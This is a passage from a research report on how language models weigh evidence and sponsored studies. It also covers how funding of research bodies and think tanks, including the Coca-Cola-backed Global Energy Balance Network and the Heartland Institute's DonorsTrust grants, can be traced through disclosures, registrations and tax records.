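For a model that succeeds 70% of the time on its own, λ must exceed 0.7, so *v* must exceed about 0.89. A sound but unremarkable first recommendation would fall short of that threshold. This helps to explain why the harness lowered success with helpful advice by 17 percentage points, compared with 16 for the simple warning.

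The experiment used only 24 tasks, four of them on websites. The adviser also knew the right answer and set out to do harm, whereas a sponsor more often selects true findings. Estimating each claim's value would make it easier to detect a harmful recommendation than a one-sided collection of accurate results.

### Evidence with no reputation behind it

Models also have to judge evidence by its content, because many sources have no reputation that a model could recognise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether six models notice when a source's statistics are impossible. Four sources in a workplace message thread gave conflicting estimates, and the model had to settle on one figure. In one version, a source backed its estimate with a survey of 2,400 and a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample of that size should give an interval more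 than 50 times wider.

Pradhan and Goley scored influence from 0, if the model followed the other sources, to 1, if it adopted the dissenter's estimate. With Claude Opus 4.5, a lone dissenter scored 0.67 when its statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. When they showed Opus only the dissenter's claim and asked for a statistical review, it identified the impossible interval every time. In one group discussion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "unrealistically precise" but still gave the source significant weight.

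Prompts again helped only in part. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no instruction made the models selectively sceptical, because models that discounted impossible statistics also discounted valid ones. Their figures are a little more encouraging. A checklist naming the exact faults to look for lowered the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 by 0.22 and that of valid ones by only 0.04, but a real system wouldn't know in advance which faults to list.

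Astroturfed expertise often looks rigorous, as Hanover's did with its coding methods and lists of limitations. These results suggest that the appearance of rigor influences models even when the numbers can't be right. Jargon unsuited to the subject had little effect, so the imitation has to be competent.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) examined how more recent models weigh genuine results when the text names no source. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were given biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene, along with up to 16 results from related experiments. The models ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three-quarters of the time. But their stated probabilities were generally too low, and on the standard measure of accuracy they did no better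 than answering 50% every time.

The models also overreacted to individual results. Igoe and colleagues compared the Bayes factor implied by each change in a model's probability with the factor that the outcomes justified. A model that overreacts twofold on the logarithmic scale treats a factor of 3 as though it were 9. Before training, the open model Qwen3 overreacted about eightfold when it answered without reasoning. Training it to state accurate probabilities brought its reactions close to the right size. Edison Scientific, the company behind the study, built the trained model, but it released the data, code and model for others to check.

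A model must weigh the evidence correctly before it discounts a study for its funding. If a sponsored study's evidence should multiply the odds of a claim by 3 before any discount, but the model multiplies them by 9, halving the update in log-odds would only bring it back to 3, the full weight an independent study deserves.

### Which models the findings describe

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all of their models in the table.

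| Experiment | Models tested, or the most recent of them |
|---|---|
| Yang and Menczer | Models available by August 2024 |
| Loru and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Germani and Spitale | o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2, Mistral |
| Schuster and colleagues | Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 3 |
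| Ashkinaze and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Pradhan and Goley | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, OLMo 3.1 |
| Robinson and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 |
| Igoe and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 |

It would be risky to apply the exact numbers from 2024 and 2025 to current products, or to assume that the problem has gone away. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, source discernment doubled from GPT-4o mini to the larger GPT-4o, then fell by almost half in the newer GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the best of the 13 models at moving towards the truth. They suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against what it knows, but judging a source requires knowledge about that source, which training may not provide. If so, more capable models may still miss a hidden funder unless someone tells them about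 it.

### The missing test of a funding statement

No published experiment appears to have changed only the funding statement of a real paper and measured how much a current model's answer changed. Two come close. Barrios and colleagues' survey, which GPT-4 Omni also answered, varied the author's interests, but it used short descriptions of research and a model that is now old. Pradhan and Goley varied a conflict-of-interest disclosure along with several other features of their message threads, which are very unlike journal articles.

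Models can read funding statements when told to. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* describes a program that extracted disclosed ties from 2,046 studies of benzene, cobalt and aspartame, after which a person decided which of the named organizations belonged to industry. This does not show how a model treats a funding statement when nobody has asked about it.

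*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) has the best design to copy. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and changed only each paper's statement of how AI was used. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, then rated the versions. Disclosing AI help with writing did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. Disclosing that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments significantly lowered three reviewers' ratings. Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points on a ten-point scale when asked for a rating alone. All six gave lower ratings to papers described as produced entirely by AI.

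A short statement can therefore change a model's judgment of an otherwise identical paper, and authors who disclose less may be judged more favorably. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences consider hiding the statement from AI reviewers. Hiding funding statements would make less sense, because funding does predict which conclusions a paper reaches.

Human trials offer a template for testing models but not a clear standard for judging them. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that a line disclosing industry funding made no significant difference to how credible Dutch psychiatrists found an abstract. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* compared abstracts that disclosed nothing, the funder, or both the funder and the authors' interests, and found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. But the specialists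 in Kesselheim's survey heavily discounted industry-funded trials. A test of models should therefore compare how much they discount sponsored research with the measured bias in that research, as well as with human reactions.

Such a test could use 150 recent drug trials, so that the models are unlikely to remember them from training, in six versions each.

| Funding statement | What the version would test |
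|---|---|
| None | The model's reaction to silence |
| A public research agency | Its reaction to a funder with no commercial stake |
| A company with no interest in the result | Its reaction to company money as such |
| The maker of the drug | Its reaction to the stake |
| An invented institute with a neutral name | How much the maker gains by hiding behind an intermediary |
| The same institute, with a second page showing that the maker pays for it | Whether the model connects the two pages |

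The model would output the probability that the drug works before and after reading each version, and the change in odds gives the Bayes factor it assigned to the paper. In the earlier example, an independent trial that favoured the drug had a factor of 4 and a sponsored one had a factor between 1.7 and 3.6. A model that assigned 4 to both would be ignoring the sponsor, and one that assigned less than 1 to the sponsored trial would be discounting it too heavily. Half of the papers should have conclusions that hurt the drug's maker, because the discount for sponsorship should largely disappear for those.

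The experimenters should also run the test both with the statement in the extract that the model reads and with it only at the end of the full paper. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the model disregarded the funder or never received the statement from the search system. With two readings of each version, one run of the test would take 1,800 readings per model. That would cost a little over $100 at the average of 5.8 cents that Leysen and colleagues paid for a review.

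## Signs of a hidden funder in the document and on the site

The search for a hidden funder starts with provenance signals, the observable traces of who produced or paid for a document, such as an acknowledgment, an author's employer or the name on a website's registration. Sponsors can add, buy or remove most of these traces, so a signal is more useful the harder it is to fake. If front groups use footnotes as often as honest institutes do, the presence of footnotes has a Bayes factor of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's trust in a document.

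### Signals ranked by the cost of faking them

The table runs from the cheapest signals to the costliest. The order is a judgment, and a sponsor's budget can change it.

| Signal | How a program reads it | What it takes to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone, footnotes, tables | The text itself | A request to a language model |
| Neutral name, methodology page | The site's title and pages | A few hours' work |
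| Website with no link to a sponsor | Domain registration | A privacy service or an outside web designer |
| Steady output in varied wording | Publication dates, text comparison | Scheduling and rewriting |
| Registered legal entity | Official registers | A form, a fee and usually a named officer |
| Named staff with a record | Author profiles and earlier papers | Recruiting real experts, or borrowing their names |
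| Long publication history | Dated archive copies, old citations | Years of work, or taking over an established body |
| Audited accounts that name donors | Filed accounts | An intermediary to stand in for the sponsor, or fraud |
| Repeated findings against the presumed funder | Conclusions compared across many documents | Giving up part of what the sponsor is paying for |

A neutral name is easy to invent. In 2012 the main sponsor of an international conference on physical activity was the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, which gave $100,000. Coca-Cola set up the institute in 2004, and a Coca-Cola executive ran it, according to *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers*. Methodology pages are just as easy to produce, as the Hanover Institute's reports showed.

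Bernisson (2026), in *A portrait of commissioned literature*, cites a 2015 proposal in which a writing company offered to develop and submit one manuscript for the drug maker Teva for $37,924. A drug company can easily afford that, but many small charities can't. Signals that cost money, such as journal articles, therefore screen out underfunded sources more reliably than they screen out dishonest ones.

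Some signals that are hard to fake also have little to do with funding. A registered entity gives readers someone to hold responsible, and experienced staff suggest competence. ILSI had both, along with decades of publications, while industry funded it. Financial accounts are more useful if they name the original donor and not just an intermediary. Repeated findings against the funder are the hardest signal to fake, because they damage the sponsor's case. However, a sponsor can easily allow one such finding, and a program can look for them only after it has some idea who the funder might be.

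A trace that a sponsor forgot to remove can be very informative, even if it would have been easy to remove. Suppose that 5% of front groups leave the sponsor's name in their website's registration, and that 0.1% of honest institutes have an interested company's name there for some innocent reason. Finding such a name multiplies the odds of a front group by 50, while not finding one lowers them by only about 5%. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is typical of careless mistakes.

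### The Global Energy Balance Network

The Global Energy Balance Network was a nonprofit that emphasised lack of exercise over diet as a cause of obesity. In July 2014, a Coca-Cola executive emailed the company's proposal for the network to a small group of academics. It described a "growing war" between public health and private industry. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) quotes the proposal's plan for the network to be an "honest broker" in that war. The executive had told two of the academics in March, "We need to be hands-off as the GEBN begins".

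The network did well on several of the signals that are harder to fake. Its leaders were professors at the universities of Colorado, South Carolina and West Virginia and had long publication records.

The Global Energy Balance Network's website didn't mention Coca-Cola until Yoni Freedhoff, an obesity doctor at the University of Ottawa, wrote to ask who funded it. In a New York Times account quoted by Medical Xpress (2015), the network's vice-president, Steven Blair, called this an oversight that the group had quickly corrected. Emails released later fit poorly with that explanation. When Freedhoff's question arrived, another of the network's leaders wrote that they would have to disclose the funding "at some point" but would prefer "to have other funders on board first". The disclosure was at the very bottom of the mission page, according to The Columbian.

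In August 2015 the New York Times reporter Anahad O'Connor looked up the site's registration and found that Coca-Cola had registered the site and was its administrator, as O'Connor explained in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Coca-Cola Funds Scientists Who Downplay Diet's Role In Obesity* (2015). The company had given the network $1.5 million to get started and had supported two founders' work with almost $4 million. Public health experts had also noticed how closely the network's language resembled Coca-Cola's.

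By then the site acknowledged Coca-Cola's support, but the registration revealed that the company also controlled the website, which few readers would guess from the word "support". The registration couldn't show who decided what the network said. A company might register a site as a favour to academics with no technical staff, and the network's president insisted that the scientists were in charge. Coca-Cola said it funded many areas of research and that this group was not unique.

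Emails obtained by the Associated Press provided better evidence in November. They showed that Coca-Cola had helped choose the network's leader and shape its mission statement, and had recommended articles and videos for the site (Fortune, 2015). The network closed about a week later, citing "resource limitations" (Fortune, 2015).

A program can repeat O'Connor's lookup in seconds, but it would often find less today because registrars commonly hide owners' names. The domain's registration date is usually still public, and it can expose a new institute that claims a long history.

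### Reading disclosures by machine

To use a funding statement, a program has to find it, pick out the names, match them to known organisations and decide which of those have a stake in the result. Older programs look for fixed patterns. *Assessment of transparency indicators across the biomedical literature* describes one that searches for headings such as "Competing Interests" and for phrases in which authors report fees or thank a funder.

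Language models can find conflict-of-interest and funding statements fairly reliably. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026) ran three open Llama models on about 300 articles from ten leading journals. The smallest model found 94% of the conflict-of-interest statements. But all except one of the articles had such a statement, so the test can't measure how often the model reports one that isn't there. For funding statements, the smallest and the newest models had F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.89. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses statements or reports false ones.

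Vinatier and colleagues checked only whether an article had a competing-interests statement, so "no competing interests" counted as one. They attribute more of the difficulty to file conversion and inconsistent journal layouts than to the models' language ability, but they tested the whole process together and couldn't measure each cause separately.

Language models can confuse people with organisations when picking out the names in a disclosure statement. *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Named Entity Recognition* (Majdik, Graham and colleagues, 2024) describes an untrained model that labelled the author "Sunakawa Y" as an organisation. Such models also mistook Eli Lilly, a drug company named after its founder, for a person. After training on hand-labelled disclosure statements, the models had F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.96. These were small, old models,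 and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The next step, matching names to organisations, is least reliable for names that appear rarely, as a newly created intermediary's usually would. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, matched funder names from the Web of Science index to standard identifiers, then checked the results for 250 papers against the papers' own acknowledgments. Of the funders they identified, 96% were correct, but they found only 73% of all the funders named, and the complete list for only 54% of papers. They failed to match 0.1% of the names that appeared at least 1,000 times, compared with 74% of those that appeared ten times or fewer.

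Deciding who has a stake still takes judgment. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* describes a program that can sort disclosed ties into up to 40 types, but it leaves that decision to a person. Authors' employers can be just as unclear. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* has an "undetermined" category for cases such as consultancies whose clients are unknown. One author of the glyphosate review worked for such a consultancy.

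A program can also look for contradictions within a paper. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports several cases in which authors named industry funding and then declared no competing interests. Some authors may think a funding statement is enough disclosure, so a contradiction is a reason to check further rather than proof of concealment.

Even perfect extraction of a funding statement would return only what the authors wrote. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, found 38 academics who appeared on Coca-Cola's published lists of people it funded but whose indexed papers declared no tie to the company. When a statement names an intermediary, extraction also doesn't show who funds that intermediary. A French trial of sweetened drinks was registered in 2014 with the Institute for European Expertise in Physiology as its funder, and Coca-Cola disclosed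 in 2016 that it had granted the institute €719,000.

### Hidden writers

Drug companies often hire medical education and communication companies, which plan and write journal articles for them. Bernisson mapped this trade using 29,911 papers. Most came from searching Web of Science for acknowledgments that mention medical writing. Another 4,784 came from writing companies' websites and from lists of commissioned papers made public by lawsuits and other disclosures. Some papers appeared in more than one source.

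The 4,784 papers are the more revealing group, because Bernisson didn't need an acknowledgment to find them. Only 18% acknowledged a writing company, 33.6% listed one among the authors' employers, and at least 48% did neither. Most of the papers that listed a writing company as an employer named the Research Triangle Institute. Without its papers, the share drops to about 24%.

That doesn't mean half of the papers were ghostwritten. Some of these companies also run studies, so their websites may list papers that their staff worked on but didn't write. Web of Science only began to index funding statements in 2008, so older papers may seem to have no funding statement even if they included one. The study is better evidence that searching acknowledgments misses much of these companies' work than of how many papers have hidden writers.

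Bernisson's map also shows when a shared writing company suggests a shared sponsor. Half of the 1,046 companies in the acknowledgments had worked for no more than three funders, but 81 had worked for more than 50. Two papers from one of the large companies may have nothing else in common, while two from a company with three clients are much more likely to share a sponsor.

Finding an unacknowledged writer requires other evidence. In one study that Bernisson describes, Gøtzsche and colleagues compared the bylines of 44 industry-initiated trials with the people named in the trial protocols and those who had analysed the data. They found ghost authors in 75% of the trials. This method works only where the protocols are available. A program can instead compare a paper's style with samples from possible writers, using features such as sentence length and the frequency of common words. This comparison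 is less reliable when several authors have edited the text or a language model has rewritten it.

To measure how accurate such a program is, researchers need papers whose real writers they know. The 229 commissioned papers that Bernisson traced through companies' internal lists would be a good place to start. Ordinary AI-text detectors can't show whether a company employee wrote a paper, because the employee may not have used AI and an honest researcher may have.

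### Networks and coordinated campaigns

Co-authorship across many papers can reveal a group of researchers that no single paper shows. Serôdio and colleagues collected 461 papers that acknowledged money from Coca-Cola or its affiliates, and linked any of the 1,496 researchers who had written a paper together. A program divided part of this network into clusters by repeatedly removing the links that most often served as bridges between people. The central clusters matched a group of academics whose close contact with Coca-Cola was known from released emails. Serôdio and colleagues judged this match by eye and gave no error rate.

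Being in the network doesn't show that someone took money. Serôdio and colleagues emailed 131 corresponding authors whose papers acknowledged Coca-Cola funding but had no authors on the company's lists. Of the 43 who answered, 29 denied receiving any funding from the company. Some had probably joined a project funded by a colleague's grant. A system that marked down every co-author would penalise many people who had no direct tie to the sponsor.

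Networks can include editors as well. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 194 of 295 papers had a known link to industry through an author or editor. Of the papers handled by editors with industry ties, 11% had authors who had recently written papers with the editor. This may be hard to avoid in a small field, but a reader who saw only the authors' declarations would miss it.

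Who cites a report can also hint at who funded it. In its evidence to a UK consultation on cigarette packaging, the tobacco industry cited 35 items by organisations or people with financial links to it, and declared the link for only three, according to *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'*. A program could record which interested parties cite a report, but companies also cite independent work that suits them.

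A program can check institutes and websites for bursts of output and reused phrasing by counting how many documents appear each day and comparing long word sequences, or the general meaning of passages, across sites. Hanover's release of 73 reports in two days would stand out, but so would an honest institute that moved its archive to a new website. Shared wording can come from a common sponsor, a press release or a standard term. "Energy balance" is ordinary scientific vocabulary, so its appearance on two sites is much weaker evidence of a common sponsor than an unusual sentence on both.

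Error rates for these methods are hard to measure because researchers seldom have a complete list of a campaign's sites. Exposed campaigns are also likely to be the clumsier ones, so a program that detects all of them may still miss a careful sponsor.

### What a journal's record says about a paper

The journal that published the glyphosate review, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, has a poor record on tobacco. Kaurov and Oreskes's article in Undark cites an analysis of the journal's papers on tobacco or nicotine from January 2013 to June 2015. Authors with tobacco industry ties had written 96% of them, and none of the papers reached a negative conclusion.

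Someone who knew only that a paper was about nicotine and appeared in this journal in 2014 could reasonably assume that its authors had industry ties. The figure is much weaker evidence about a paper on another subject, or about the glyphosate review, which appeared 13 years before the period began. The journal has since changed editors and refuses work supported by tobacco companies, so penalizing it for its old record would now affect the wrong papers. Even for a 2014 paper, the authors' names and employers are better evidence of industry ties than the journal's average.

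A good journal is no guarantee either. Serôdio and colleagues found 389 papers funded by Coca-Cola and certain affiliates, spread across 169 journals, including the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. That is about two papers per journal, so excluding enough journals to remove most of these papers would also have removed much of nutrition science.

A journal's record can be more informative when the reader knows who owns the journal. InScience Communications, the writing company acknowledged most often in Bernisson's collection of papers, belongs to the publisher Springer Nature, and at least 119 of its papers appeared in Springer Nature journals. This is a reason to ask how those journals handle such papers, though it doesn't show that they accepted them without proper scrutiny. In an extreme case, the journal itself was a warning sign, because the *Australasian Journal of Bone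 and Joint Medicine*, an Elsevier title, carried what were essentially disguised advertisements for Merck's painkiller Vioxx.

### Small honest institutes

A new institute with two staff, one donor and no audited accounts may be a front group, or it may just be small. Its founders may have hidden their names on the website's registration to avoid harassment. They may use AI to write because they can't afford an editor, and their reports may sound alike because one person writes them.

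Counting such features as separate evidence can lead to a serious error. Suppose that 80% of front groups have no audited accounts, 80% have few named staff and 80% have a new website, while each feature occurs in only 20% of honest institutes of all sizes. Each feature would have a Bayes factor of 4, and multiplying the three would give 64. If 5% of institutes are front groups, an institute with all three features would appear to have a 77% chance of being one.

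But most of the honest institutes with one of these features have the others too, because all three come from being small and new. Suppose each feature occurs in 70% of small, new, honest institutes. The factor for each is then 0.8 ÷ 0.7 = 1.14, and for all three it is about 1.5. The probability that the institute is a front group then rises from the same starting 5% to only 7%. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a system should compare an institute with honest ones of similar size and age.

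The signals that take the most time or money to produce are the least fair to small institutes, which can't show a long history or pay for an audit. But they can name their funders on a web page at almost no cost. A false statement is also easy to publish, but unlike a missing page, it gives journalists and former employees a specific claim to disprove.

### Sponsors who learn what is checked

A signal becomes less useful once sponsors know it matters. A sponsor could test its pages against a detector before publishing them, much as Parscale's team did with its imitation AI platform. After the Coca-Cola case, any competent agency would keep its client's name out of a website's registration. Sponsors can also spread reports over several months, have a language model vary the wording, and recruit academics who already agree with them.

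A group can also list its main sponsor among other supporters, so that the sponsor is disclosed but stands out less. The network's leaders hoped to add other funders before disclosing Coca-Cola, and one asked whether listing their universities as supporters would "pass the red face test". A group that lists five supporters looks more independent than one that lists a single company, even if that company provides nearly all the money. A program that only counts names would miss this, so it also needs the amounts.

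Keeping the checks secret would delay this adaptation, but then honest institutes would not know how to clear themselves. Sponsors have more difficulty controlling statements that different people make for different reasons. When Serôdio and colleagues compared Coca-Cola's lists with authors' funding statements, only 42 of the 907 authors they had identified appeared on the lists. Many of the others may never have received a grant themselves, but their papers still showed that the lists left out funded research. To prevent such discoveries, a sponsor has to keep its records consistent with those of every grantee, university and journal involved.

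## Funding databases and what they miss

When a page and its website don't reveal a sponsor, records kept elsewhere may. Drug companies report what they pay doctors, charities list the grants they make, and lobbyists register their clients. The table compares the main databases of these records.

| Database | What it records | Who must file | How current it is | Can a program query it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
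| Open Payments | Payments from makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies to US doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals | The companies | Each year's payments appear by the end of the next June | Yes |
| US non-profit tax returns | Income, spending, officers and grants made, but rarely donors' names | Most tax-exempt bodies with income of $50,000 or more | Up to about two years late | Yes |
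| US foreign-agent register | Contracts, fees and published material | People who do political or publicity work for foreign principals | Days for contracts and material, six months for accounts | Partly, since many documents are PDFs |
| EU Transparency Register | Lobbyists' clients and costs, and the main funders of non-commercial bodies | Organisations that want to lobby EU institutions | Registrants update it yearly | Yes, as bulk files |
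| Crossref and OpenAlex | Funders of academic papers | Nobody; publishers supply the data by choice | Continuous, with gaps | Yes |
| Think Tank Funding Tracker | Money from governments and Pentagon contractors to 75 US think tanks | Nobody; researchers copy published donor lists | 2024 figures in March 2026 | It is a searchable website |
| Industry documents archive, University of California, San Francisco | Companies' internal documents | Nobody, apart from companies bound by a court or settlement | Often decades late | Yes, by full text |
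| DeSmog, SourceWatch and U.S. Right to Know | Profiles of organisations and people | Nobody; staff or volunteers write them | Varies by page | Only as ordinary web pages |

Filing rules determine which sponsors can appear in a funding database. Open Payments, a US government database, would not record a payment like the one the sugar trade made to its Harvard reviewers, because food producers don't have to report. The EU register requires a think tank to name a contributor only if the contribution exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of the think tank's budget. A think tank with a €5 million budget could therefore take €400,000 from a company without naming it.

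The foreign-agent register can hold evidence of hidden funding before the press reports it. Piro, a registered agent, filed a copy of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) on 7 August, a week before Politico revealed who was behind the institute. But a program that looked for Hanover among the registered agents would have found nothing. It would have had to search the text of the filed documents, where the notice naming the Israeli government agency comes at the end.

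Crossref, which registers identifiers for academic papers, and OpenAlex, a free index of research, can list the funders of many papers at once. They mostly repeat what the authors declared, so they are little help in finding a sponsor the authors left out.

### Tracing the Heartland Institute's money

*Obstructing action* (Brulle, Hall and colleagues, 2021) describes a congressional hearing at which Senator Sheldon Whitehouse held up the book *Why Scientists Disagree About Climate Change*. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Illinois, had published it and mailed it to thousands of schoolteachers. Whitehouse wanted to know who had paid. The institute's 2024 finances show how far public records can answer such a question.

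A researcher would start by finding Heartland's employer identification number, 36-3309812, because an organisation usually keeps this number when its name or address changes. The news organisation ProPublica publishes US non-profit tax returns for free on Nonprofit Explorer, and the *Nonprofit Explorer API* lets a program request an organisation's filings by this number.

ProPublica's *Heartland Institute* page shows that the institute received $3,322,323 in contributions in 2024, which was 99.2% of its income. It lists the president's salary and the board members, but no donors.

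Donors that are charities or foundations have to list their larger grants, so the next step is to search their returns for Heartland's number. It appears three times in DonorsTrust's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. DonorsTrust gave Heartland $973,000 for general operations, $25,000 for environmental research and $25,000 for its Center on Climate and Environmental Policy. These grants total $1,023,000, about 31% of the contributions Heartland reported for the year.

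DonorsTrust runs donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts that let donors make grants without being named as the source. A donor pays money into an account and later recommends a grant, which DonorsTrust pays. Its public tax return lists the grants but not the account behind each one. DonorsTrust must also give the tax authority a list of its large contributors, but a public charity can keep their names out of the public copy, so someone tracing a grant through these filings can't get past DonorsTrust to the donor.

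The return does show that most of DonorsTrust's money came from large donors. DonorsTrust received $2.20 billion from 2020 to 2024. To show that it depends on more than a few people, it had to calculate how much each donor gave above 2% of its total support, or about $46 million over the five years. These excess amounts add up to $1.32 billion, 60% of everything it received. The return doesn't show how many donors exceeded the 2% limit, or whether any of them recommended the grants to Heartland.

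Some contributors to DonorsTrust are public anyway, because private foundations must report their grants. Those reports still wouldn't connect a foundation to Heartland, since DonorsTrust made $284 million in grants to hundreds of recipients that year.

Undisclosed donors gave Heartland about $1 million through DonorsTrust in 2024, but a careful answer couldn't attribute that money to an oil company. DonorsTrust describes its donors as "conservative- and libertarian-minded", according to AllSides' *Organization Funding Right Wing Media*, so using it suggests something about the donors' outlook but doesn't show whether they have a financial stake in climate policy.

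Commercial services that automate this lookup can miss most of an organization's funding. Grantable's *The Heartland Institute* lists $861,000 in grants for 2019 to 2024 and puts a family foundation first, with $150,000. Heartland's tax returns show about $23.6 million in contributions over the same six years, so the profile accounts for less than 4%. In 2024, DonorsTrust alone gave Heartland more than the profile's six-year total.

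Granted AI's *Heartland Institute* counts only grants reported on the form that private foundations file. DonorsTrust files a different form, so its grants don't appear. Impala's *The Heartland Institute* includes a ChatGPT-written summary that lists Fidelity's charitable fund and the National Philanthropic Trust among the "major funders". Both run donor-advised funds, so the summary presents intermediaries as the source of the money. A language model that retrieved either page could give a precise but badly wrong answer about who funds Heartland.

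### How much money is untraceable

Heartland is one of many organisations that oppose action on climate change, and Robert Brulle has twice tried to trace their funding. *Institutionalizing delay* (2014) examined 91 organisations with a combined income of just over $900 million a year. Grants from identifiable foundations supplied about $64 million of it. Most of the identifiable money came from conservative foundations, and a growing share passed through DonorsTrust.

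The 2021 study extended the period to 2003–2018 and covered 128 organisations. Brulle and colleagues collected 49,354 grants from 3,787 foundations, worth $2.65 billion. The organisations received $9.77 billion in total contributions, 74% of which came from sources the researchers couldn't identify. That share ranged from 25% to 100% for individual organisations.

DonorsTrust and its sister body, Donors Capital Fund, made 13.7% of the grants that the researchers found. Foundation grants were about 26% of contributions, so these two funds supplied about 3.6% of the total. Adding that to the other 74% explains why the paper concludes that nobody can identify the source of "over three-quarters" of the money. Donor-advised funds are a small part of the problem in this sample, because most of the untraceable money never appeared on any grant-maker's return. But the funds' share was growing, and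 donor-advised funds of all kinds made 18% of the grants in 2018.

The identifiable share rose from about 7% in the first study to 26% in the second, but that doesn't mean donors became more open. The 2014 sample included trade associations, which get most of their income from members' fees. The second study covered only charities and social welfare organisations, and compared grants with contributions alone.

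Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from the 74%. Some of the unidentified money may be small gifts from ordinary supporters, which no one is deliberately hiding. And most of it didn't pay for work on climate change. To estimate how much did, the researchers collected 615,000 documents from the organisations' websites and used software to sort them by topic. They then multiplied each organisation's spending by the share of its documents that were mainly about climate or energy. This gave about $36 million a year, compared with average contributions of $616 million. Counting documents is a rough guide to spending, since a book mailed to thousands of teachers costs far more than a blog post.

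### How often authors and institutes fail to disclose

Open Payments lets researchers check what medical authors disclose against what companies say they paid. In a 2022 *BMJ Open* article, James Baraldi and colleagues did this for 118 physician-authors of clinical trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* in 2017. They looked at general payments, such as consulting fees, travel and meals. Companies had paid 106 of the physicians, and 86 of those (81%) had received payments they didn't disclose.

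Many of those payments may have been trivial, such as meals, and companies sometimes report payments incorrectly. But the 23 best-paid authors received $6.32 million and did not disclose $3 million of it, which is too much for meals to explain. A system that relied on the authors' statements would have missed nearly half of that $6.32 million.

Company lists can also be incomplete, as Coca-Cola's were. If a company's list and a paper's funding disclosure disagree, either may be incomplete.

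Think tanks usually have no duty to publish their donors. The Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, built the Think Tank Funding Tracker from the lists that some of them publish voluntarily. The first edition covered 50 US think tanks and scored each one on five yes-or-no questions. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, in *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), reported these results:

| Disclosure | Think tanks | Share |
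|---|---|---|
| Full | 9 | 18% |
| Partial | 23 | 46% |
| None | 18 | 36% |

On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* explains that think tanks that only partly disclose their funding keep some donors anonymous, leave out the amounts or publish their donor lists irregularly.

The updated tracker covers 75 foreign policy think tanks, and 30 of them (40%) disclose nothing about their funding, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*. The share was 36% before the sample grew by half, so the rise doesn't show that think tanks have become more secretive. The $32 million in the title, which combines $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, is a minimum because it leaves out any such money that went to the 30 nondisclosing think tanks.

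Responsible Statecraft also cites an annual survey by On Think Tanks, an organisation that studies the sector, which found that 35% of North American think tanks disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. The North American figure is lower than the tracker's, where 60% disclose at least something, but the survey covers different think tanks and may set a different standard for disclosure.

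### Why records are missing or hard to find

Databases built from tax returns miss small and informal organisations. ProPublica explains that a US non-profit with income below $50,000 only has to send an electronic "postcard" confirming that it still exists, and Nonprofit Explorer leaves out these filings. A website with no legal entity behind it, like Hanover, doesn't file a return at all.

Tax returns also arrive too late to help with a new institute. DonorsTrust's president signed its 2024 return on 13 November 2025, so a grant from January 2024 stayed out of the public record for at least 21 months. *Where are the 2019 (and 2020) 990s?* (Koob, 2021) explains that a six-month extension and IRS processing time can delay a return's release by two years. ProPublica's *IRS Hasn't Released Nearly Half Million Nonprofit Tax Records* reported a backlog of nearly half a million returns. Its *Nonprofit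 Explorer Adds a Million New Form 990s* reported that the IRS later cleared the backlog by releasing more than 900,000 filings. During such a delay, a program that found no recent return could easily have mistaken an active charity for a dormant one.

Names cause trouble even when the return is available. DonorsTrust's return contains several kinds of mismatch:

- One recipient had changed its name. The return lists $1.45 million for the Fair Lines America Foundation and adds "now American Redistricting Project" in brackets.
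- The State Policy Network appears under three addresses. Only its identification number shows that the grants, worth $9.8 million together, went to one organisation.
- The Texas A&M Foundation received $5 million for the university's Center on the Structural Constitution. The centre's name appears only in the column that describes the purpose of the grant, so a search of recipients would miss it.
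- The part of the form that covers foreign grants gives a region but no name. An unidentified organisation in Europe received $250,000.

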